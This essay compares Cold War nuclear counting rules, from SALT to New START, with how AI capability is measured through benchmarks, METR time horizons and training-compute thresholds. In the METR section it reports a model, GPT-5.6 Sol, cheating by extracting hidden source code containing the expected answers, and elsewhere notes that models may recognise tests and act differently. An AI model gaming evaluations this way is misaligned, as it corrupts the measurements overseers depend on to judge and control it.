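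Team B, however, was mainly concerned with Soviet intentions, which no count of bombers could settle. In 1993, government auditors concluded that officials had exaggerated the Soviet threat. Caspar Weinberger, Secretary of Defense from 1981 to 1987, replied, "You should always use a worst-case analysis in this business," arguing that the country could not risk being wrong.

### The stockpiles that neither side disclosed

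The total number of Soviet nuclear weapons remained uncertain even after analysts could count missile silos. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council estimated it at about 33,000, including some 13,000 on long-range weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reported Phasing Out Older Warheads*. Four years later Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, said the stockpile had peaked at 45,000 in 1986. That was 12,000 more than most people had believed, according to the newspaper's *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*. Mikhailov also revealed that Russia had more than 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, over twice the usual estimate.

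If he was right, the West had missed about a quarter of the Soviet stockpile. The uncounted warheads were probably mostly shorter-range weapons, spares and old warheads awaiting dismantling, since those were the hardest for satellites to find. Outsiders have not been able to check his total, because no treaty has limited whole stockpiles or required either country to declare its total.

The United States first published the current size of its stockpile on 3 May 2010. It had 5,113 warheads in September 2009, down from a peak of 31,255 in 1967. American and Soviet diplomats therefore negotiated all their Cold War treaties without an official figure for how many nuclear weapons either country had.

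### How SALT produced a common count

American and Soviet negotiators agreed on common numbers by limiting launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that missiles are fired from, which were easier to count than missiles or warheads. When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) began in 1969, American satellites could photograph silos and submarines in port or under construction, but not the warheads inside a missile or missiles stored under a roof. Launchers were also large, slow to build and difficult to hide. The limit did not cover spare missiles, but a missile without a launcher was much less useful in a sudden attack.

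When the talks began, Soviet diplomats worked from American figures for Soviet forces and used American names for Soviet missiles, because their own government treated the real figures and names as military secrets. One Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, reportedly took an American delegate aside and asked him not to discuss details of Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians. Even in the late 1980s, Soviet authors who published figures for Soviet forces nearly always took them from Western sources.

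The Interim Agreement that the talks produced in May 1972 avoided the problem for land-based missiles by not stating how many either country had. Each country promised to start no new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, so each side only had to watch for new construction. American officials believed the limits came to 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, but Soviet officials did not have to confirm the second figure. The agreement did set numbers for submarine-launched missiles because it allowed some growth in them. A protocol let the Soviet Union go from 740 of these missiles to 950 if it retired older launchers, and let the United States go from 656 to 710 on the same terms.

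Each government also had to be able to keep monitoring the other's forces. Article V of the Interim Agreement allowed each country to check the other's compliance by "national technical means". The agreement did not define the term, but in practice it meant a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, which it could use without entering its rival's territory. A decade before the agreement, Soviet diplomats had denounced satellite photography as espionage. Each side agreed not to interfere with the other's sensors, and not to deliberately hide its forces in ways that would impede verification. Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed the same day, contains the same terms. A standing commission would meet regularly to deal with doubts about compliance.

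Multiple warheads (MIRVs) were harder to monitor because a photograph of a closed silo does not show whether the missile inside has one warhead or ten. But a country would not rely on a new MIRV system without flight-testing it, and the United States could use radars and ships to count the warheads that Soviet missiles released during tests.

Under SALT II's counting rules, once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. Likewise, if a type of launcher had been built for MIRVed missiles, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher, whatever was inside it. The treaty also prohibited encrypting radio data from missile tests where this would impede verification.

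The rule could produce a number that both sides knew was wrong. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Ukraine, the Soviet Union had single-warhead missiles in some silos and MIRVed missiles in others, and American analysts could not reliably tell the silos apart. Soviet negotiators objected to counting all the missiles there as MIRVed, but eventually agreed. The resulting count overstated the number of MIRVed missiles, but both countries could calculate it from what they observed.

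### The SALT II data base

When Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979, their governments also exchanged figures for their own forces, the first official exchange of its kind. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, reportedly said that the exchange had repealed four hundred years of Russian history.

| Category | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
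| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |

American intelligence probably learned little from the Soviet figures, since it had been counting the same silos and submarines for years. The exchange mattered more because it committed the Soviet government to a figure. Before it, Washington had an estimate of the Soviet total and Moscow knew the actual number, but neither could be sure what the other would accept as the starting point for reductions. Afterwards they had a common list, and if a satellite found an extra silo, American officials could compare it with the Soviet declaration.

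The countries had intended to update the figures regularly. But the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty, and SALT II never entered into force. Eleven years passed before the two governments exchanged a comparable set of numbers.

### From launchers to warheads

START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, limited warheads as well as launchers. It attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. A Soviet SS-18 counted as ten and an American Minuteman III as three, even if a particular missile carried fewer. The United States declared 10,563 warheads as of September 1990 and the Soviet Union 10,271. These totals differ by less than 3 per cent, but each government was counting its own forces under rules that both had accepted, so they are not two independent estimates of the same force.

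START required inspections of strategic forces on a scale the two countries had never before allowed. Inspectors visited missile bases to check the declarations. Mobile missiles have no silos to photograph, so American monitors stayed permanently outside the Soviet factory that made them, at Votkinsk, and counted the missiles as they left.

New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each missile instead of using an attributed number. For verification, every missile, launcher and bomber had a unique identifying code. Each country gave the other a database of its forces, updated it every six months and sent a notification when, for example, a missile moved to a repair facility. Each could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons.

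At an ICBM base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads were on each deployed missile. The inspectors picked one missile. The hosts opened its nose, keeping the warheads covered to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. If the hosts said an object was not a nuclear weapon, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

The inspectors saw only a sample, so their chance of finding a violation depended on its size. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on a fraction *f* of its missiles, and inspectors examined *n* missiles chosen at random. Their chance of finding at least one would be:

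P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Ten inspections would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding a missile with extra warheads if a tenth of the missiles carried them, but about a 10 per cent chance if only one in a hundred did. Inspections were therefore much better at detecting a large violation, which might matter militarily, than a small one. They also gave a potential cheat reason to worry, since a single discovery would expose the whole declaration as false.

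The inspections made the missile figures reliable, but New START's total still depended partly on a convention that counted each bomber as one warhead. The treaty also excluded shorter-range weapons and warheads in storage. The United States disclosed a stockpile of 3,748 warheads as of September 2023, more than twice the 1,550 that New START allowed it to deploy.

### The failed count of troops in Central Europe

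In 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, opened the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks in Vienna to reduce their armies in Central Europe. The two sides needed a common count of troops but never agreed on one. NATO proposed limiting each alliance to 700,000 ground troops in the region. It estimated that it had 777,000 and the Pact 925,000, so under its proposal NATO would withdraw 77,000 soldiers and the Pact 225,000.

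In 1976 the Pact presented its own figure of about 805,000 soldiers, which meant it would have had to withdraw only 105,000 to reach the same ceiling. The gap between the estimates was at least 120,000, and widened when NATO revised its estimate upwards. By the Pact's count, the two armies were already close to equal, which supported its preference for cuts of similar size on both sides.

Soldiers are much harder to count than silos. A satellite can photograph barracks and the tanks parked outside, but it cannot show whether a division has all its soldiers or half of them. Western analysts identified units and estimated how many people each contained. They also had to decide whom to count as a soldier, because Eastern armies used conscripts for construction and other work that civilians often did in the West. The Warsaw Pact's totals were not detailed enough for NATO to find out which units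 explained the difference between the Pact's figures and its own.

A compromise number would have hurt both alliances politically. If NATO had accepted the Pact's figure, it would have given up its claim that the Pact was far stronger and needed to make larger cuts, and if the Pact had accepted NATO's, it would have admitted to supplying false data. The SALT negotiators had avoided a similar problem by using American figures without requiring Soviet officials to endorse them, and by freezing construction. But an equal ceiling on troops required a starting figure that both alliances accepted, and the troop negotiators found no rule for assigning soldiers to units comparable to SALT II's rule for assigning MIRVs to missiles.

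In December 1985 the Western countries dropped their demand that the two sides agree on figures before the first withdrawals. They proposed that 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet troops leave and that inspectors then check the remaining forces. The two sides could not agree on the inspections either, and the talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

The talks that replaced them succeeded quickly, partly because they counted equipment, which is easier to identify and inspect than soldiers. The resulting Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in November 1990, limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The talks also succeeded because Mikhail Gorbachev had announced large unilateral cuts in December 1988 and communist governments fell across Eastern Europe a year later. But the new count missed tens of thousands of weapons that the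 Soviet Union had moved east of the Urals before signing, where the treaty did not apply.

### Nuclear transparency in 2026

The United States and Russia stopped most of their exchanges before New START expired. They suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. They last exchanged figures in September 2022, when Russia declared 1,549 deployed strategic warheads and the United States 1,420. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, but his government said it would stay within the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its data and most notifications, although it published a total of 1,419 warheads in May 2023.

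The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein mentioned reports of an informal understanding that both sides would avoid drastic steps for six months while discussing a new agreement. Those months passed without talks. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had proposed keeping the main limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper in August that there was no dialogue and Russia saw no point in further proposals. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" because experts would need a long time to work through the details (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

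In their declaration in Shenzhen that November, the presidents promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" among the United States, Russia and China, according to the text published by Xinhua, but gave no date. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

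Under a 1988 agreement separate from New START, the United States and Russia notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, and give the launch area and expected landing area. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. The notices reduce the risk that one side will mistake a test for an attack, but they contain no information about the size of either force.

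Both countries still have satellites, far better than Corona, that can count silos, submarines and bombers. But they have lost the right to look inside each other's missiles. Either could add warheads to its existing missiles without building anything that a satellite would easily notice. This is the SALT II problem again, but now without an agreed rule for how many warheads to count on each missile.

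Disputes about estimates have also returned. A monograph from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2023) argues that the Federation of American Scientists, which publishes the most widely used independent estimates, undercounts Russia's nuclear weapons. In its foreword, Robert Joseph, a former American arms-control official, calls the undercounting "seemingly ideologically motivated". Wohlstetter made a similar complaint about official forecasts in 1974, but this time there is no new Russian declaration to compare with the estimate.

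China has never exchanged such data with either country. It has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Outsiders estimate its warheads from satellite photographs of silos and bases, from how much plutonium and enriched uranium it could have produced, and from assumptions about how many warheads each missile carries. In December 2025, the US Defense Department put the stockpile in the low 600s as of 2024 and expected it to exceed 1,000 by 2030.

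In 2021 independent researchers used commercial satellite images to find about 300 new silos in China's northern deserts. The silos would hold about 300 warheads if China put a single-warhead missile in each, about 900 if each missile carried three warheads, and far fewer if China left many silos empty as decoys. In 2025 the U.S. Defense Department thought China had loaded missiles into more than 100 of the silos.

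## AI benchmarks as a measure of capability

Analysts can count China's silos from space, but an AI model has no comparable outward feature, so researchers measure it by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes. The result depends on many choices that have nothing to do with the model, even though it looks as exact as a warhead count.

### How a score is made

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, contains several hundred problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. A model can reason at length and run Python code, but it must finish within a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It submits a short program that returns the answer. The score is the percentage of problems answered correctly, with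 missing answers counted as wrong.

Most of these details could be different. The software that connects a model to its tools (a harness or scaffold) can change a score greatly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The same model scored 62.7% under the benchmark's standard interface, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. Scores also depend on how much effort the model applies. On the hardest FrontierMath problems, MindStudio reports that Astra scored 98% when it wrote out its reasoning and 83% when it did not.

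Even with an identical set-up, a model's results can vary between runs. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the organisation ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice on the hardest FrontierMath problems in 2025. The model solved six each time, but not the same six. Counting a problem as solved if either run succeeded raised the score from 13% to 17%.

Safety features complicate scoring further. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocks some requests that look dangerous, and a tester can then either record a failure or let a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that testers chose differently. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded the weaker model answering on about 8% of tasks, so the firm's published score for Fable 5 partly measured Opus 4.8.

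A model's training data may also have included the test items or discussions of their solutions. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in a web browser's code, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. Some of that drop may be because the new items were harder. Evidence from FrontierMath is more reassuring. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and could see 28 of its 48 hardest problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's model solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that the company had never seen. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that access helped.

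Finally, the answer key can be wrong. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark. Scores rose, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Such errors distort absolute scores more than comparisons between models.

### Saturation

Tier 4 is the hardest group of FrontierMath problems. When Epoch AI introduced it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro reached 13% that autumn, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved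 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private, or 97.6%. The corrections account for part of the rise, but not most of it.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. A model far better than Astra could solve only one more problem on Tier 4. The practical maximum is often below 100%. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020 on which GPT-3 scored 43.9%. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. Since 2024 every leading model has scored between 88% and 93%, and developers have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

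Tier 4 lasted fourteen months. The negotiations that produced the first SALT agreement took longer than that.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One response to saturation is to link easy and hard benchmarks on a common scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is:

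score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With α set to 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model three units above it should score 95%. The formula also reflects saturation, because a fourth unit adds only three percentage points.

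Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought it closest to those scores. No model needs a score on every benchmark, provided that the benchmarks have enough models in common.

The scale has no natural zero, since adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty score leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Unlike warhead counts, the scores therefore can't be compared as ratios, and a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80.

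Epoch AI publishes an interval with each score. In its figures for late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 (151.5 to 158.4) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0). The intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be the reverse. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, or roughly 13 points on the published scale, so an interval seven points wide covers about half a year of progress.

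Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the record score on Epoch AI's scale, 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. But Jaeho Lee had put Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Epoch AI refits the scale as results come in, which can change a model's score long after its release.

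Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot really capture a model's capability. In Jaeho Lee's breakdown, Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 in software engineering. A government worried mainly about cyberattacks might reasonably care more about the software engineering scores.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. It introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it should have a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR paid professionals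 to do the work and averaged the times of those who succeeded.

The fitting uses the same S-shaped curve as Epoch AI's index:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Each model attempts about 230 tasks several times, and METR finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. To get an interval, it repeatedly draws random samples from its tasks and results and refits the curve to each one.

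The horizon for 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, so a model with those values may be unreliable on tasks that take an afternoon.

By spring 2026 the best models were solving most of METR's longest tasks, none of which takes a person more than about 30 hours. On 8 May METR published a result of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

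In the newest result, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate of the model's capability depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs that involved cheating.

| Model | Treatment of the results | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
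|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Standard | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating counts as failure (standard) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs with cheating left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of the three GPT-5.6 Sol figures as robust. In October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found that METR had not published a time horizon for any newer frontier model.

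The statistics can also produce strange results near the benchmark's ceiling. In a review of its own assumptions, METR (2026) altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's performance. This happened because failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out METR's public tasks reduced the same model's estimated horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. METR's Joel Becker told Timothy Lee that adding or removing a single task might move an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

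### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software first. The company described "a leap" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had done both in every major operating system and web browser. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action.

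Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an early reaction that Anthropic's announcement of the Mythos model "smells overhyped", since outsiders could not test the model and did not know how much people had helped it. The podcast host Rob Wiblin published an alarmed explainer days after the announcement, but later, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities.

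Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and separated the two skills. For exploiting flaws, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models roughly equal, which Epoch AI found understandable because several early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview and others used benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated.

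No unsaturated benchmark existed for finding software flaws, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. In May the count was 262% above the 2025 level. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and that much spending might have produced a surge even with older models. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

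The evidence supports Anthropic's claims about exploitation but does not settle how large the advance in discovery was. In much of the public argument, people used one name for two different skills and for two versions of a model. The blogger Zvi adds a third source of confusion in *Claude Mythos #3*, arguing that the model did not break from the trend once one allows for its greater size and the time since earlier releases.

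### Rankings in November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, scoring 65 across nine sets of tests (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Epoch AI's index also had these two models at the top, but roughly level. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reversed the order, placing GPT-6.2 Astra first, although it judged that model bad at software engineering.

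The rankings on the two indexes are fairly close, and closer than they were for the previous generation. GPT-6 Astra then ranked first on Epoch AI's index but fourth on Artificial Analysis's, according to noze.

The differences come largely from what each index includes. Kan and colleagues left out government and real estate in favor of fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and AI research. Money also affects the result. Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per Artificial Analysis task, by O'Shei's figures, so a ranking with a fixed budget might look quite different.

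### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what its name implies. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) systematically reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that weak construct validity was common. Around half of the benchmarks tried to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining them, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

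The term "time horizon" is easy to misread. METR (2026) stresses that it is not the length of time a model can work alone, since models usually finish their tasks much faster than people. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do a day of someone's job. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, whereas most jobs depend on background knowledge, colleagues and changing goals. The models did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks.

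To compare benchmark scores with real work, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. This is one small organisation's judgement of its own kind of work, but it compares the index with a job that the index's makers know well.

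Models can also sometimes recognise a test, so their behaviour in it may differ from their behaviour in ordinary use.

### Agreement on the trend

Defenders of these measures can reply that the overall pattern matters more than the noise. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. This means the scores account for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm. Their formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, while METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes.

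The pace looks similar too. Ho and colleagues' trend corresponds to a time horizon that doubles about every five months. Metavert reports METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, a little over four months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other activities, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels.

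This is good evidence that AI is advancing quickly, and any government would find it hard to dismiss. It is weaker evidence for precise comparisons, because two measures that both rise steadily for years will correlate strongly even if they disagree about which of today's models is ahead. The measures also differ on how much progress has sped up. Epoch AI calculates a 90% acceleration in its own index from April 2024, but a 40% acceleration in METR's measure from October 2024. Such figures could be enough for rivals who only need to see that a danger is growing, but the intervals are too wide to determine whether a particular model falls above or below a treaty limit.

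### Warhead counts, scores and harm

Warhead counts had some of the same faults. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, a rule as arbitrary as any benchmark's scoring rule, and missile counts left out accuracy. Some estimates also came from interested parties. The US Air Force gave the highest forecasts of Soviet missile numbers, and AI developers now publish their own scores on the day they release a model.

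But Washington and Moscow agreed on their arbitrary rules for counting warheads and kept them for years. AI developers have not settled on one version of even a single index, since Anthropic, as Zvi notes, calculates its own variant of Epoch AI's. Warheads also remained a usable unit throughout the life of a treaty, whereas a benchmark that separates the best models when talks begin may be useless before they end.

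A treaty limit on benchmark scores would create another problem by reversing developers' incentives. Developers now want high scores and look for the harness and settings that produce them. Under a limit, they would want low scores, which they could get by using a poor harness or a low effort setting. The Soviet Union had no similarly easy way to hide its existing silos from photographs.

Warhead counts and AI benchmarks differ most in how easily they can be converted into an estimate of harm. McNamara's analysts left out fire, but they could calculate deaths from yield in steps that a Soviet analyst could repeat. No one has published a comparable formula for AI, because the harm depends on who can use the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. A higher score on a test of cyber skills could mean more damage or less, because the same ability that lets a criminal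 break into a hospital's network lets the hospital find the weakness first.

Tests in realistic conditions have not yet settled how capable models are in practice. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated attacks on whole networks, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models. But AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Tom Quinn wrote for the news site Digit. Specialists also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk from AI that speeds up AI research and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support it. One of the report's main pieces of evidence was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR thought revealed little about the overall level of risk.

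Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, described in Epoch AI's review, may come closest to a score in units of harm. It contains 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. Models attack copies of these contracts, and Anthropic reports the result in simulated dollars stolen. Mythos Preview broke into every one. The dollar figure measures loss, but only for contracts with a known weakness and no one defending them.

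## Chips and training compute as the thing to count

Instead of testing AI models, governments could count the computing power (compute) behind them, which is probably AI's nearest equivalent to counting missile silos. AI chips are physical objects, and very few firms can make the best ones. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components, Taiwan's TSMC makes both the advanced silicon wafers and the packaging for the leading designers' chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, housed in data centres large enough for satellites to photograph. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

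A count of chips indicates how much computing a country could do, while training compute is the amount used to train one model. Lawmakers have so far written their thresholds in training compute, although a rival can observe chips much more easily.

### The training-compute formula and the legal thresholds

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

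C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens of training text. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N includes only the ones in use.

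Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 that California and New York use.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the category of models with systemic risk. The text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still contained this presumption as of 27 July 2026. The Commission can also place models that fall below the threshold in this category, and it can change the threshold without a new law. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can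 now inspect AI models, block market access*.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) explains. New York copied the California definition of a frontier model almost word for word, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but will not enforce its law until January 2027. Both states use revenue as well as compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that they define a "large" frontier developer by annual revenue of more than $500 million.

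Congress could override both state thresholds. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September that would also override state AI laws.

### Gains in efficiency

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose efficiency triples every year. After two years, a developer could match the model in the example with 3.6 × 10^25 / 9 = 4 × 10^24 operations. The new model would be just as dangerous as the old one but would fall below the EU threshold. The compute needed to match the old model would drop below that threshold after about 14 months.

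Measured rates are close to this assumption on average but vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the improvement at 2 to 6 times a year. At the lower rate, developers could match the example model from below the EU line after about 22 months, and at the higher rate after about 9. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects estimates made in different ways:

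| What researchers measured | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 times |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 2.5 times | 1.4–8 times |
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | 1.5–6.8 times |

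Even the averages may mislead. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found in its own experiments that the gain could be as little as 20-fold for very small models. It attributes 72% of the progress (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute to a single change, the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. A yearly rate makes such jumps look like steady progress. When Ho and colleagues looked directly at models with similar training compute, they found that the best models' capability rose by anywhere from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. That range is roughly 2 to 38 points on the published scale of Epoch AI's index.

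This makes it hard to write a treaty with a threshold that falls automatically. Over three years, the threshold should fall to an eighth if efficiency doubles every year, but to less than a two-hundredth if efficiency improves sixfold every year. Inspectors would also have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at a threefold yearly gain, training that required 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. It adds that progress could speed up if AI takes over more of the research.

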